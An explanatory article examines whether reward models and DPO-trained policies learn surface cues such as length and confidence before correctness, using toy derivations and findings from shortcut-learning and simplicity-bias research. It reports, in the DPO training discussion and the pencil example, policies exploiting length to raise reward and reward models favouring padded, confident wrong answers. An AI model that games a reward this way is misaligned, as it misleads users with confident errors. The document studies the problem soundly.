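# Do neural networks learn tone, length and confidence before correctness?

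## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Neural networks that learn from human judgements of text often end up favouring responses that are long, neatly formatted or confident. One common explanation is that a network learns these surface cues early in training, and factual or logical correctness later, if at all. A surface cue is any property of a response that a reader can identify without judging whether the response is right, while a content feature is a property that depends on its being right. Whether this explanation is true matters most for reward models, which score responses in place of human judges, because developers then train chatbots to raise those scores.

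Suppose someone asks what twelve pencils cost at three for two dollars, and a reward model has to rank two responses. The first, "8 dollars," is correct. The second takes four paragraphs to praise the question, set out a numbered method, multiply twelve by two and conclude that the total is without any doubt 24 dollars. If length and confidence affect the model's score more than correct arithmetic does, it will rank the second response higher.

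Researchers build such cases on purpose. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, had an open language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempt grade-school maths problems 100 times each to collect wrong answers and concise correct ones. They then had the model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often whether it was concise or padded, so any difference between the two rates measures length bias. Because the test is run on a finished model, it doesn't show when the bias developed.

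### From raw text to a reward

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Gradient descent takes a small batch of examples, calculates which way to adjust each weight to lower a measure of error (the loss), updates the weights, and repeats. Each update is a step, and each full pass through the training data is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training. Researchers need checkpoints to study the order in which a network learns things.

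A chatbot goes through several rounds of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to reproduce good example responses. The next stage uses preference pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, usually by a human rater. A reward model trains on these pairs. It starts as a copy of a language model, but outputs a single number.

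The standard training rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of response A. The probability that A beats B is then

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The margin, m, is the chosen score minus the rejected score, and the loss on a pair is −log σ(m). The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, about 0.05 at a margin of +3, and about 3.05 at −3. The gradient of the loss with respect to m has size 1 − σ(m), so a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 3 affects the update to its margin about twenty times as strongly as one that it ranks correctly by 3. Once the easy pairs have large positive margins, they contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and most of what remains comes from pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

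The last stage trains the chatbot itself, called the policy. With reinforcement learning, the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training raises the score minus a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned starting point. Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on the pairs. It still defines an implicit reward, which is the log of the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability before training, multiplied by a constant. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) generalizes this to show that any two language models define an implicit reward. An extra term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the margin between two responses. A test built for reward models therefore works on DPO checkpoints too.

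### How good a cue is, and how easy it is to use

Two quantities determine which cue a network learns. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) named them in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. The first, predictivity, is how often a cue agrees with the training label. For length in a preference dataset, it is the accuracy of always choosing the longer response. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, found this accuracy to be 55.7% on one set of human-labelled answers to questions, not much better than chance.

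Availability is how easily the network can extract the cue and use it. Hermann and colleagues varied it in synthetic data by making a cue's signal larger or by scrambling it with layers of nonlinear transformations. Outside synthetic data, researchers have no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists candidate definitions of "simple" (low-frequency functions, functions that a smaller network can learn, functions with a short description) and notes that researchers have not settled on one.

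If "available" just means "whatever the network learns first", then the claim that networks learn available cues first is true by definition. To test the claim, someone must be able to identify the surface cues beforehand, on other grounds. The definition used here, that a surface cue can be read off without judging correctness, makes this possible and leaves room for the claim to be false. In practice, though, a cue's availability is not independent of how well it predicts the true label. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability rose when its correlation with the true label rose.

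### Three meanings of "before"

"Surface before correctness" can mean that the network fits the surface cue earlier in training. It can also mean that the network needs fewer examples to learn the cue, or that the finished model relies on the cue even though correctness fits the training data at least as well. In this last sense, "before" refers to priority rather than time.

A very small reward model is enough to distinguish these. It adds a length signal and a correctness signal, each multiplied by a weight that starts at zero. The label always favours the correct response, which is also the longer one in four out of five training pairs. The rest are conflict pairs, in which length favours the incorrect response.

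Suppose the length signal is ten times as large as the correctness signal. The first training steps then change the score almost entirely according to length, so the model gets pairs wrong when length and correctness favor different answers. Further training fixes these errors, because only correctness ranks every pair correctly. The model therefore learns length first, but doesn't rely on it by the end of training. A handful of pairs would have produced the same result, provided that they included some where length and correctness agree and some where they conflict.

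In another example, length is an ordinary-sized signal, and correctness depends on a thousand separate facts. Each fact has its own weight and is relevant to one pair in a thousand, but its signal is large enough to make up for its rarity. When the model trains on plenty of data, correctness leads from the first step because it is the more predictive cue. But if the model is trained to the end on only fifty pairs, those pairs cover at most fifty of the facts. On pairs that depend on the other facts, the model ranks by length because that is the only relevant weight it has learned. Length therefore needs less data than correctness, even though it never leads in the full run.

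The last case again has a single correctness signal, but the training data has no conflict pairs and the length signal is 1.2 times as large as the correctness signal. Both weights grow from the first step and stay in the same proportion. Whether it has trained on five examples or five thousand, the model gets pairs of equal length right and conflict pairs wrong. The finished model still relies on length, even though neither cue was learned earlier or needed less training.

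Published results usually address one of these meanings. Hermann and colleagues measured the last of them. They compared trained networks with the statistically best classifier for the same data and found that a network can rely on the less predictive cue if that cue is sufficiently more available. Their measure describes networks at the end of training, so it doesn't show which cue they learned first.

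Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, addressed the number of examples. They treat learning as compression. A candidate rule costs a fixed number of bits to describe, plus a number of excess bits for every example that it predicts imperfectly. With N examples the total is

cost = (bits to describe the rule) + N × (excess bits per example).

A crude rule takes few bits to describe but more bits to encode each example, so it gives the shorter total description when N is small. If the better rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe but 0.1 fewer bits per example, the switch comes at 10,000 examples. To test this, Marty and colleagues trained fresh networks on datasets of different sizes, in which a handwritten digit's colour was the easier cue to the label and its shape was the more reliable one. Networks trained on more data relied less on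 colour and more on shape. Across all their set-ups, including one with a third cue, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976.

That strongly supports the second meaning in this setting. However, they estimate a rule's description length from how quickly a network learns it as examples are added, so "simple" comes close to meaning "learned from few examples" by construction. They also train a separate network for each dataset size, so the result doesn't show the order in which a single network learns rules during training.

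People confuse the first two meanings, "early" and "few examples", because reward models often train for a single epoch. Every step then brings new examples, so learning something earlier also means learning it from fewer examples. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model this way in batches of 64. At that batch size, a model has seen 32,000 different pairs by step 500. Separating the two meanings takes a second set of runs that repeat small datasets for as many steps as the large one.

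### The decisive test

Testing whether a network learns surface cues before correctness requires three kinds of held-out pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response. In the first kind, the cue agrees with correctness (for example, the correct response is longer). In the second, the two responses match on the cue. In the third, the cue conflicts with correctness (the incorrect response is longer). The test is to score every checkpoint on all three kinds, starting as near to the first training step as possible.

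If the model learns the surface cue first, accuracy should go roughly like this. The figures are invented and only the shape matters.

| Point in training | Cue agrees | Cue matched | Cue conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Early | 85% | 52% | 18% |
| Middle | 90% | 68% | 45% |
| Late | 93% | 85% | 78% |

The fall below 50% in the last column is informative because a model that has learned nothing would get half of the conflict pairs right by chance. To score lower, a model must be using a cue that favors the wrong answer. If the model learned correctness first, the conflict column would rise from the start. If it learned correctness and the surface cue together and weighted them equally, the conflict column would stay near 50% while the matched column rose. If the conflict column falls and never recovers, the result shows that the model relies on the surface cue,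 but not that it learns correctness later, since it may never learn it.

The test includes matched pairs because a model can learn something about correctness and still fail conflict pairs. In the last toy case above, the model ranked matched pairs correctly from the first step but failed every conflict pair to the end. The matched column shows when the model starts to respond to correctness, which may be long before the conflict column shows correctness outweighing the cue.

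Margins are a finer measure than accuracy. If the score is roughly the sum of a content part c and a surface part s, the average margin is c + s on agreeing pairs and c − s on conflict pairs. At every checkpoint, half the sum of these two averages gives c, and half their difference gives s. Matched pairs provide a check, since their average margin should be close to c if the sum is a fair description of the score.

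*Learning from Failure* (2020) reported a similar curve for classifiers trained on data with a misleading attribute. The loss on examples that fitted the attribute dropped quickly to zero, while the loss on conflicting examples rose at first and began to fall only when the other loss was near zero. This happened when the attribute was easier to learn than the task. With a harmless attribute, the two losses were almost indistinguishable. Both losses were measured on training examples, and a network can also lower its training loss by memorising the conflicting examples one at a time, so the test needs held-out pairs.

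Much of the published evidence on reward models lacks the measurements from early in training needed to test the claim. RM-Bench, a public benchmark, sorts its pairs into the same three kinds, and Wang and colleagues report accuracies of 87.6%, 70.6% and 42.4% for their model before any correction. The last figure is below chance, so the finished model still leans on style. A single measurement at the end of training cannot show whether accuracy was rising, falling or flat. Singhal and colleagues tracked the margins of individual training pairs from epoch to epoch, but to reduce noise they left out the first epoch, when a surface-first phase would be most likely.

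*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) instead splits test pairs by whether the chosen or the rejected response is longer. This exposes a length-biased model, which does well when the chosen response is longer. Those pairs make up 58% of the data, so the bias can raise the model's overall accuracy. But the chosen response is the one the rater preferred, and a conflict pair, as used here, requires someone to have checked which response is correct.

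In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) evaluated checkpoints over two epochs of DPO training. The policy's win rate against other responses peaked early in the first epoch, while its responses kept getting longer. They suggest that training exploits length quickly and then fails to fit harder features of quality. This is a reasonable guess, but the curves cannot confirm it because a win rate combines correctness with everything else that affects the judge's choice.

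### What else could bend the curve

The most awkward problem is that a reward model already has leanings from its base model when its training starts. Christian and colleagues trained reward models on two bases, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, with the same preference data and settings. Every 1,000 steps, they used each model to rank its whole vocabulary as answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama version ranked words about achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma version favored words about love and family. The gap was widest at the start and narrowed over the first four checkpoints, but then it stopped narrowing and did not close.

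None of those words concerns length or correctness. But a preference that is strong early and weaker later looks the same whether the model learned it first or, as here, inherited it from the base model. Scoring the model before training doesn't help much, because a new output layer usually starts with random weights, so its scores mean little, and a DPO policy at step zero gives every response the same implicit reward. Christian and colleagues instead ranked the words by the base models' own log probabilities and found the same split. Their first checkpoint comes after 16,000 pairs, at 16 pairs a step, so it could easily miss an early phase.

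Pretraining can also have the opposite effect. Marty and colleagues argue that a pretrained network has already done part of the learning that complex features require, so it could learn them from smaller datasets. A reward model built on a strong base model might then learn correctness about as fast as style, in which case the order found in networks trained from scratch need not apply.

Differences in difficulty are harder to deal with. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy on matched pairs of 98.6% for harmful requests that call for a refusal and 52.2%, close to guessing, for code. On conflict pairs, the same model scored 96.9% for refusals and 29.1% for code. The low score for code is little evidence about order, because the model could barely tell right code from wrong code even on matched pairs. Counting characters is also easier than checking a program, so we would expect a model to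 learn it first. A fair comparison would train on each cue alone, measure how long each takes to learn, and then test whether the gap between them in the mixed data is larger than the difference in difficulty would predict.

Frequency is another confound, because length differs in nearly every preference pair, while any one fact matters in very few. The position paper *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) argues that an apparent preference for simple patterns may be a preference for common ones, if simple patterns happen to be common in the data. Networks also don't always learn shortcuts first. In a bird-classification dataset with two planted shortcuts, *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* found that the network learned one faster than the true label and the other more slowly.

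The remaining problem is with the labels. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that length may be a legitimate feature, because a longer answer can hold more information. If so, a model that uses length on ordinary pairs is not making a mistake. To show that a model is wrong to use length, we need pairs with an independently checked answer, such as maths problems or code with tests.

Raters may also share the bias. If they pick the long wrong answer in most conflict pairs, a reward model that reproduces their majority verdict will stay below 50% on the test, and further training on those labels will not produce the recovery. So each checkpoint should be scored twice, once against the rater's label and once against the truth. The same caution applies to automatic judges. Singhal and colleagues used language models in place of human raters and warned that these models might also have a length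 bias.

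## A reward model with two cues, worked through

A reward model with only two weights, both starting at zero, has no base model to inherit leanings from, and its training data can have exactly known statistics. It is also small enough to solve by hand. Its score is

r = w_s × (surface cue) + w_c × (content feature).

The model trains on the Bradley–Terry loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this kind of training as logistic regression on reward differences, and here the regression has two inputs. In practice, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers often build a reward model by putting a small linear layer on top of a language model's final hidden state, the list of numbers that the network computes from the text. If only that layer were trained, and only two directions in the hidden state mattered, the result would be this two-input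 model.

Suppose the surface cue favours the chosen response in 60% of pairs and content favours it in 75%, independently. The two responses always differ by 3 on the surface cue and by 1 on content. Both cues then favour the chosen response in 45% of pairs, content alone favours it in 30%, the surface cue alone in 15%, and neither in 10%.

### Where the two weights start and end

With small steps, each weight changes at a rate equal to the average, over all pairs, of (1 − σ(m)) times the chosen-minus-rejected difference on that cue. At the start every margin m is zero, so the first factor is ½ for every pair. The rates are

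- surface weight: ½ × (0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3) = 0.3
- content weight: ½ × (0.75 × 1 − 0.25 × 1) = 0.25

A cue affects the ranking through its contribution to the margin, which is its weight times the size of the difference. The surface contribution therefore grows at 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 per unit of training time, 3.6 times as fast as the content contribution, which grows at 0.25. A larger difference both produces a larger gradient and multiplies the resulting weight, so a cue's contribution initially grows at a rate of size² × (predictivity − ½).

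The same four groups of pairs also determine the final contributions of the surface cue, a, and the content cue, b. Where the cues agree, raters side with them 45 times for every 10 times they don't, so the loss is lowest when a + b = log(45/10). Where the cues disagree, raters side with content 30 times for every 15 times they side with surface, so b − a = log(30/15). Solving the two equations gives a = log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 and b = log(0.75/0.25) = 1.10. A cue's size affects how fast its contribution grows, but its final contribution depends only on its predictivity.

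### A conflict pair through the crossover

On a conflict pair, the model's margin for the correct response is b − a. Solving the equations numerically gives the path below. One unit of training time is 1/(learning rate) passes over the full data, or 100 passes at a learning rate of 0.01.

| Training time | Surface contribution | Content contribution | Conflict-pair margin | Probability given to the correct response |
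|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 | −0.11 | 47% |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.15 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.22 | −0.13 | 47% |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 64% |
| End | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.69 | 67% |

The surface contribution is nearly complete by time 1. The content contribution overtakes it just before time 2 and takes many times longer to reach its final size. The final 67% is how often the raters sided with content when the cues disagreed (30 times out of 45).

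The dip in probability is shallow, but it looks like a collapse when measured by accuracy because every conflict pair in this example is the same. The model ranks all of them wrongly from the first step until the crossover and all of them correctly afterwards. Real pairs vary in length and difficulty, which would smooth the accuracy curve. The model ranks pairs matched on the surface cue correctly from the first step, since their margin is just b.

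Of the three meanings of "before", only the one about time holds here. The model learns the 60% cue earlier than content, the 75% cue, but the finished model relies more on content. Content also takes less data to detect. Distinguishing a 75% cue from a coin toss at two standard errors takes about 16 pairs, while a 60% cue takes about 100.

Developers can make the early lead permanent, though, by stopping training before time 2, which leaves a model that fails every conflict pair. Strong weight decay, a penalty on the squared weights, has much the same effect. If the penalty holds both weights close to zero, the gradients stay close to their starting values and the contributions settle near the original ratio of 3.6 to 1.

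### The same cues at equal size

If both sizes are set to 1 and everything else stays the same, the surface contribution starts growing at 0.1 and the content contribution at 0.25. The conflict-pair margin rises from the first step and never falls below zero. The two contributions still end at 0.41 and 1.10. With these predictivities, the surface cue leads at first only if its differences are more than √2.5 (about 1.6) times as large as those of the content feature.

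In this model, "surface first" is a claim about the relative size of the two cues. Size here means how far the network's internal representation moves when a response gets longer or becomes wrong, so counting words can't settle the claim. The optimiser also matters. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, rescales the step for each weight separately. Its first step on the full data would move both weights by the same amount, so the cues' contributions would start at 3 to 1 with the original sizes and 1 to 1 with equal sizes, however predictive each cue is.

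### What extra layers change

A deep network reaches its score through several layers of weights, and this changes the timing. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case in which every layer is linear and the loss is squared error. They split the relation between inputs and targets into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s that measures how strongly input and target correlate. With one hidden layer, the network's response u to a mode follows

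τ du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is one divided by the learning rate. A network with no hidden layer would follow τ du/dt = s − u. The additional factor of u makes the difference. When u is tiny it barely grows, then it rises steeply and levels off at s, so the learning curve is S-shaped. Starting from a small value ε, the time to learn a mode is about (τ/s) × ln(s/ε), which makes it roughly inversely proportional to the mode's strength.

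Suppose two uncorrelated cues have correlations of 0.5 and 0.2 with the label, meaning they are right 75% and 60% of the time. Without a hidden layer, the network gets halfway to learning both at 0.69τ. With one hidden layer and a starting value of 0.001, it learns them in stages. It gets halfway on the stronger cue at 6.2τ, when it is less than 6% of the way on the weaker one. It gets halfway on the weaker cue at 13.2τ.

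But in this case the network learns the content feature first. Saxe and colleagues assume whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and rescaled to equal variance, and whitening removes the size advantage that put the surface cue ahead. In raw units, the strengths in the original example would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 for the surface cue and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 for content, so the surface cue would start ahead again. Their result shows that depth can lengthen the delay between learning one feature and the next, but the order still depends on the features' strengths, so the result is not evidence that networks learn superficial things first.

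Their simulations of a network with a nonlinear activation function followed similar curves, although they warn that this probably depends on the problem. They also found that pretraining can shorten the initial delay in learning by starting the relevant modes near full strength instead of near zero. This works when the main patterns in the inputs line up with those the task needs. A reward model starts from a pretrained network, so its stages may be much less distinct than the formula for small starting weights implies.

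Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, found that size still matters when the network is nonlinear and trains on a logistic loss. They analysed a classifier with one hidden layer of units that output zero for negative inputs. The time it needs to reach a given confidence on a class is approximately inversely proportional to the product of the input's size and the class's frequency. The exact solution requires very restrictive assumptions, including that every example in a class is the same vector. With more layers, the network still converges faster on larger inputs, but the advantage shrinks.

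### When one cue already fits the data

So far the surface cue has been wrong in 40% of pairs, which left many errors for content to correct. Suppose instead that it agreed with the label every time, with its size back at 3. Its contribution would then grow without limit, and each increase would shrink the factor 1 − σ(m) that scales the updates to both weights. At time 20 the surface contribution would be about 5.1 and the content contribution 0.23, compared with about 1.07 at the same time in the original example. The content contribution would take roughly 20,000 units of training time to reach 0.4, even though content is as predictive as before, because there would be hardly any gradient left to learn it from.

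Tachet des Combes and colleagues named this gradient starvation. In their analysis, one feature appears in every example of a class and another in only a fraction λ of them. Neither appears in the other class, so either one is enough to identify the class. They stop training once the network is 99.99% confident on the common feature. At λ = 0.1, its confidence on an example with only the rarer feature is at most 72%, and at λ = 0.01 it is at most 52%, close to chance.

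*Gradient Starvation* (2020) gave the idea a general definition, in which one feature starves another if making the first stronger lowers the trained network's response to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two features of unequal strength whose learning is coupled, in a network so wide that it behaves as a linear function of its weights, trained on the logistic loss with weight decay. It also demonstrates the effect in a small network with 500 hidden units, trained to separate two classes of points. When the classes overlap slightly along the horizontal axis, the network uses both axes, but it almost ignores the vertical axis once the points are shifted just far enough for a straight line to separate them. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this.

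By that definition, the original two-cue model has no starvation once it is fully trained without weight decay, because enlarging the surface cue leaves content's end point at 1.10. Human preference data probably resemble that case more than the separable one, at least for any single cue. Length, for instance, did little better than chance in the question-answering data that Singhal and colleagues examined. A cue that is right in 60% of pairs cuts the gradient on those pairs only from 0.5 to 0.4. Starvation is a more serious worry for a large model trained for many epochs, since it could fit nearly every pair by combining several surface cues or by memorising.

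### Preference distinguishability

The two-cue model takes the cue sizes as given, but for a real language model we have to measure them. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) proposed a similar quantity, which they measure before training begins.

They used a set of statements written to match or contradict particular personas, with 500 of each kind per persona. The language model reads a statement, is asked whether it would say such a thing, and learns through DPO to prefer "Yes" for matching statements and "No" for the rest. Im and Li take the model's final hidden state for every statement and average it over each group. The distance between the two averages, D = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, is the preference distinguishability of the persona. (They write it as d^Δ, where d is the number of entries in the hidden state.)

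The link with training speed comes from the calculation that gave 0.3 and 0.25 above. Before the first update every margin is zero, so every example has the same weight in the gradient. The first update to the output layer then points along the difference between the two averages, and its length is proportional to D. Their Theorem 4.1 extends this to later steps. It assumes that the hidden states are not too spread out and that the learning rate η is small enough, and it sets DPO's multiplying constant to β′/√d. With high probability, the output weights W after t steps satisfy

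‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6 β′ η t × D/√d.

The limit on how far the weights can move therefore grows in proportion to D and to the number of steps. When the hidden states vary less, two further theorems guarantee that the decision boundary turns towards the line joining the two averages, and that accuracy reaches a certain level if that line already separates enough of the examples by a wide margin.

For several personas trained together, Im and Li define a priority level. Let b_i be the difference between the two averages for persona i, b̄ the mean of these differences over all personas, and b* the longest of them. Then

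P_i = (b̄ · b_i) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b*‖).

The numerator is proportional to how much the first update improves the model on persona i. If two personas have perpendicular differences of length 3 and 1, their priority levels are about 0.95 and 0.11, a ratio of 9 to 1, because length is squared here, as size was in the two-cue model. The priority level also depends on the angle between a persona's difference and the mean. If that angle is more than 90 degrees, the priority level is negative, and the first update makes the model worse on that persona.

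Im and Li tested this on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. They first trained one persona at a time and updated only the unembedding layer, the last layer, which turns hidden states into token probabilities. Across five personas, the loss fell faster for more distinguishable personas. It fell slowest for "subscribes to average utilitarianism" and fastest for "subscribes to Buddhism". The distance the weights moved grew roughly linearly, as the bound allows, and faster for the more distinguishable personas.

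They then trained all the weights for one epoch and found the same ordering on both training and test statements. When they trained two personas together, the loss curves were clearly separate for a pair with a large gap in priority ("risk seeking" and "acts like it wants to help humans but does not care about that") but stayed close together for a pair with a small gap ("desire to influence world" and "subscribes to Islam"). Similar patterns appeared in Mistral-7B, another open model.

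Distinguishability also changes during training. DPO pushed the two groups of hidden states further apart, and a model already trained with DPO learned the opposite labels faster than the original model did. A ranking of cues by distinguishability in the base model may therefore become outdated as training proceeds.

The experiments are better evidence for an order of learning than the theorem is. An upper bound on how far weights can move doesn't show that they move that far, or that the loss falls. The proof of the second theorem also contains a lower bound of the same form, which holds for a limited number of steps under that theorem's tighter conditions. But for the weights belonging to "Yes", the constant is 3 in the upper bound and 1/16 in the lower bound, so the bounds alone guarantee that one persona's weights move further than another's only if the first persona is more than 48 times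 as distinguishable as the second.

The personas are also a poor test of whether models learn surface cues first, because none of them is defined by length, formatting, tone or factual correctness. Buddhism isn't more superficial than utilitarianism in any useful sense. The runs support the general rule that a model learns well-separated distinctions faster. To apply that rule to reward models, we would measure the separation between long and short responses, and between right and wrong ones, in the same hidden states. If the separation by length were larger, we could predict in advance that the reward model would learn length before correctness.

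Even then, distinguishability could understate the problem, because it combines size and predictivity in one average. In the two-cue model, the average chosen-minus-rejected difference is nearly equal for the two cues, at 0.6 for the surface cue and 0.5 for content. The surface cue's early contribution to the margin grows only 1.44 times as fast as content's when averaged over all training pairs, but 3.6 times as fast on a conflict pair. This is because the surface cue differs widely between responses but favors the chosen one on some pairs and the rejected one on others, so most of its effect cancels out in the average.

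### From two cues to many

The two-cue model also treats correctness as one feature, although it usually depends on many separate facts. Im and Li (2024) help address this in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO* by tracking each pair's margin instead of the weights. In their equations, every training pair affects the margins of the others, and the effect is stronger when the pairs have more similar hidden states and the same preferred and rejected answers. A pair's effect on the others weakens as its own margin grows.

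They assume K separate concepts of equal strength, with equal numbers of examples. Their bounds on how fast the margins grow are proportional to 1/K, so the model learns each concept more slowly when there are more of them. In DPO runs on 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 personas, average margins grew more slowly as personas were added. Because the concepts are equally strong, this setup can't test which one is learned first. Still, if length were one concept present in every pair and correctness were split among thousands, by the same reasoning the model would learn length faster, even if each fact were as distinguishable as length.

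*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion less formally. A preference label doesn't record why the rater preferred a response, so a Bradley–Terry model has to infer the reason from patterns across many pairs. If most of the better responses are detailed or polite, training may raise the weight on detail and politeness even in pairs where they are irrelevant. In mathematics, the paper's example, a model may score solutions by their detail because checking the answer is harder. This explanation combines how often a cue accompanies the better response with how hard correctness is to check, and only the effect of frequency follows from the equations above.

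*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) still uses the two-cue set-up. It simulates rewards that depend on "core" and "spurious" features, first with a model that is linear in the features and then with a network that has two hidden layers. The network receives 20 numbers in which a fixed nonlinear function has mixed the two kinds of feature, so it can't simply put a weight on each. This is closer to a real reward model, which takes text as input and has no separate input for length. However, training ends by refining the network's weights towards a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. The simulation is therefore useful for studying which features a finished model relies on, including reliance that more data would not remove, but it gives little evidence of the order in which the model learned them.

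## Classifiers trained with planted shortcuts or wrong labels

Most of the direct evidence about which rule a network learns first comes from image classifiers and synthetic data, where the experimenter decides which rules fit the labels. Some researchers plant a shortcut, so that an easy cue and a harder feature both predict the label. Others mislabel some examples, so that a general rule fits most of them and the network can fit the rest only by memorising them. The results seem to conflict, because networks often learn the shortcut when there is one, but usually learn the general rule first when some labels are wrong.

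### Simple features against complex ones

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) measured a feature's simplicity by how many cuts a classifier needs to separate the classes, a definition that doesn't depend on what networks learn. A linear feature needs one cut, because all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate in five or seven bands, so a classifier needs four or six cuts. In one dataset, each example combined a linear feature with 49 five-band slab features, and any one of the 50 was enough to determine the label.

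To see which features a trained network used, they shuffled a feature's values between test examples, which breaks its link to the label. They measured how well the network's outputs still separated the classes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shuffling the linear feature lowered the result to 0.5, while shuffling all the slab features left it at 1, so the network had ignored 49 features that each predicted the label perfectly. It could have learned them, since networks trained on the same amount of data without the linear feature reached 100% accuracy.

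The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues stacked a handwritten digit on top of a photograph. One class had a zero above a car, and the other had a one above a truck. On this and two similar datasets, four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.54 when the digits were random, and 1.00 when the photographs were random. One of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4% accuracy when it trained on the photographs alone.

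The two-cue reward model helps explain why networks rely so little on slabs. A cue's weight initially grows in proportion to the difference between the two classes' averages on that cue. Slab features are symmetrical about zero in both classes, so this difference is zero, and a model with one weight per feature would never learn them. A network with hidden layers can learn them by combining its inputs nonlinearly, but it starts learning the linear feature earlier. For a simplified dataset with one linear feature, one three-band slab and many noise inputs, Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer ends up with weights on the linear feature roughly √d times as large as those on the slab, where d is the number of inputs. The slab weights hardly change from their starting values.

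A simple feature that is always right is an extreme case because it can leave the other features with little gradient, so Shah and colleagues also tried a linear feature that was right only 95% of the time, alongside seven-band slabs that were always right. The networks reached 94.0% to 94.9% test accuracy and dropped to chance when the linear feature was shuffled. Searching 180 combinations of training settings, with up to ten million updates each, did not improve the results.

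Their training accuracy was much higher, at 98.4% to 99.9%, so they fitted most of the examples that the linear feature got wrong. They did this without learning the slabs, which would have explained all of those examples, so they must have memorised the ones they fitted. A test of learning order therefore needs held-out examples.

These measurements come from finished networks, so they don't show the order of learning. Another experiment is relevant to reward models because they also start from a pretrained network. Shah and colleagues took a network that already classified perfectly by slabs, the more complex feature, and continued training it on data that also had a linear feature. The network came to use the linear feature but kept some of its reliance on the slabs. When they first mixed its weights with random ones, with the random weights making up half or more of the mix, the trained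 network used only the linear feature.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that demonstrations like these use semi-synthetic data because the field has no general and rigorous definition of a feature. This limits how far the demonstrations apply to text, where nobody can count the cuts needed to separate true answers from false ones.

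### When the easy feature is less reliable

A network can rely more on a less reliable feature if that feature is easier to extract. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained a five-layer network on strings of 32 zeros and ones. The first 16 digits carried an easy feature that a single linear layer could read. The other 16 carried a hard feature that depended on an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two things is true, so no digit was informative by itself. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied how often the easy one did. To measure how much the network used each feature, they tested it on data in which the other was uninformative. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one.

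The network had only 256 training examples, which may partly explain this. If the compression account of Marty and colleagues applies here, a larger training set might have favoured the hard feature.

Hermann and Lampinen also measured availability before training, which avoids the circularity of calling a feature "available" because a network learned it. They ran images through an untrained network and tested how accurately a linear classifier could recover each object's colour, shape and texture from the network's internal activity. Colour was the easiest to recover, then shape, then texture. When they trained networks on images in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly, the networks represented colour more strongly than shape, and shape more strongly than texture, which was the same order as in the untrained network.

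It also shows that a superficial cue isn't always the easiest to learn. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, tend to classify objects by texture, a standard example of a shortcut, whereas people use shape. On these synthetic images, however, the networks favored shape. Which cue is easier to learn depends on the data and the architecture.

Hermann and colleagues later varied predictivity and availability separately. In one set of runs the shortcut was right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, but the shortcut's signal was 64 times as large. They measured how closely a network's decisions followed the shortcut compared with the core feature, and subtracted the same quantity for the statistically best classifier:

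shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the best classifier.

The result lies between −1 and +1, and zero means that the network uses the shortcut as much as the statistics justify. One example network scored 0.53. Bias increased with the number of layers. Networks without nonlinear units were nearly unbiased, but one hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a bias.

The result for linear networks agrees with the two-cue reward model, where the size of a signal affected only the speed of learning. In nonlinear networks, signal size also affected what the trained network relied on. Reward models are deep and nonlinear, so the result for nonlinear networks is more relevant to them.

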